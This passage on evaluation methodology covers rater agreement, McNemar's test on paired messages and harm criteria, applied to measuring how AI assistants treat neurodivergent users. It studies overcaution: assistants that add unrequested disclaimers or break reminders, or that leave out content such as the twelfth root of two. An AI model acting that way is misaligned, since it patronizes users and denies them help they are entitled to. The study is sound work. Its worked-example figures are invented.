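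**Measuring agreement.** The two main annotators of the news paragraphs gave the same label 86 percent of the time, but their agreement was only 0.41 after correcting for chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, makes a similar correction. For two raters who each give every reply a yes or a no, the expected part is:

Expected disagreement = 2 × yes labels × no labels / (all labels × (all labels − 1))

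Suppose two people rate 100 replies. They both label 10 patronizing and 80 not patronizing, and they disagree about the other 10. Together they gave 30 yes labels and 170 no labels, so the disagreement expected by chance is 0.256. The observed disagreement is 0.10, so Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.256, or 0.61. Alpha is lower than their 90 percent agreement because random labels in the same proportions would have agreed on 74 percent of the replies.

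Krippendorff's alpha suits this kind of test because it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so no single rater has to read all 10,000 replies. It can also treat a disagreement between "mild" and "severe" as smaller than one between "none" and "severe". Researchers often want an alpha of at least 0.80 and accept 0.67 for tentative conclusions. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* used the lower threshold, but agreement between its two LLM judges fell below it on pathologizing and infantilizing.

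Agreement may well be low among neurodivergent raters too. Among the autistic people who annotated the story about an autistic engineer for Smith and colleagues, agreement was only 0.18 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance. When two autistic adults labelled 100 sentences about autism for Rizvi and colleagues' study of rewriting, they disagreed on 52, about as many as if they had tossed coins. Low agreement can come from vague instructions, careless work or real differences of opinion. Showing raters some of the same replies again two weeks later can help distinguish these causes. A rater who is consistent over time but disagrees with everyone else probably has a different standard.

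A majority vote would hide these differences between raters. Rizvi and colleagues published every annotator's label for AUTALIC as well as the majority label, and Smith and colleagues kept any phrase that at least two people had flagged for a similar reason. If three in ten autistic raters object to an assistant's reply, reporting that figure would be more informative than calling the reply acceptable. If many people dislike a kind of reply and many others value it, the assistant should offer it as an option rather than use it by default.

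### A worked example

In an invented test, 200 people each contribute one matched pair, and the assistant replies once to each version. The researchers count unrequested disclaimers.

| | Disclaimer in the neurotypical version | No disclaimer in the neurotypical version |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclaimer in the neurodivergent version** | 12 | 24 |
| **No disclaimer in the neurodivergent version** | 9 | 155 |

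The assistant added a disclaimer to 18 percent of its replies to the neurodivergent versions and 10.5 percent of its replies to the others, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily explain this difference. It uses only the 33 pairs in which just one version got a disclaimer. If style had no effect, the disclaimers in these pairs should be split about evenly between the neurodivergent versions and the others.

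McNemar's statistic = (24 − 9)² / (24 + 9) = 6.8

If style had no effect, a value this large would occur about 1 percent of the time (p is about 0.01), so style probably did affect the replies. The size of the effect is less certain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 13 percentage points, so the effect could be anything from a small nuisance to more than a doubling of the rate.

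The result would be weaker if disclaimers were only one of the seven measures in the table. Testing seven measures raises the chance of a false positive, so a common correction requires p to be below 0.007 for each, and here it is 0.009. The researchers should therefore choose their main measure before they collect any replies.

McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. If 20 people had written ten pairs each, one person with an unusual style could account for much of the difference, so the researchers should compare averages for each writer. Running each message ten times doesn't produce 2,000 independent pairs either, so it is better to average the runs for each version, subtract one average from the other within each pair, and test the 200 differences.

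A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show equal treatment. If the real difference were 3 points and the versions disagreed about as often as they do here, a test with 200 pairs would detect that difference less than one time in five. To show that any difference was below 2 points, a company would need about 1,600 pairs, even if its test found no difference.

### When a difference is harmful

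A statistical test can't show whether a difference between replies is bad for the user. To judge that, researchers can ask whether the user requested the difference, whether it helps with what the user is trying to do, and whether the user would endorse it after seeing both replies. Wohn and colleagues asked something close to the last question. They showed interviewees pairs of replies and asked which was better and whether the two should differ in some cases.

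The best person to answer is whoever wrote the message, because only they know what they wanted. They should see the replies in random order, without being told which version of the message produced each one. The table applies the three questions to some invented differences between replies.

| Difference in the reply | Requested? | Helps with the goal? | Endorsed? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
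| Short steps, after the user asked for steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Acceptable |
| Short steps that nobody asked for, with the same content | No | Usually | By most | Acceptable if easy to turn off |
| A reminder to take breaks, in an answer about gears | No | No | By few | Harmful |
| No twelfth root of two | No | No | By few | Harmful |
| No carbon monoxide warning, after the user asked for brevity | Brevity only | No | Possibly | Harmful |

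Endorsement isn't enough in cases like the carbon monoxide one, because someone who doesn't know about the danger might happily choose the shorter reply. People may also get used to simplified answers and come to prefer them. Endorsement should therefore usually settle questions of tone, layout and comments about the user, but not whether a reply may leave out a fact the user needs to decide safely.

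Asking people which reply they endorse could also reveal a benefit. If the 24 people in the worked example mostly preferred the reply with the disclaimer, the researchers should doubt their definition of "unrequested". They should also show people the nine pairs with the opposite result, since some neurotypical writers may have wanted a caveat they didn't get.

### Genuine crises

An assistant could pass the tests so far by never mentioning anyone's wellbeing, so the test also has to include messages from people in real danger, written in every style. Some should be almost identical to the harmless messages. The organ enthusiast's message could appear once as she wrote it and once with an added sentence saying that she has been awake for three nights and no longer feels she needs sleep. A good assistant would answer her question both times and raise the lack of sleep only the second time.

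Other cases should state the danger indirectly or without emotion. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark of 2,046 inputs about crises, including suicidal thoughts and self-harm, on which models did particularly badly when the signs were indirect or ambiguous. Clinicians and neurodivergent people who have been through a crisis could write the messages together, since nobody should ask a person in crisis to write test material. Wang and colleagues didn't release their own questions because reading them might distress vulnerable people, and testers should take the same care with crisis messages.

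Researchers should report the rates of missed crises and false alarms for each writing or reasoning style, since an overall average could hide a disparity. An assistant could treat every style equally and still miss half of all crises, so companies should also set a minimum standard for recognizing danger and compare styles only among assistants that meet it.
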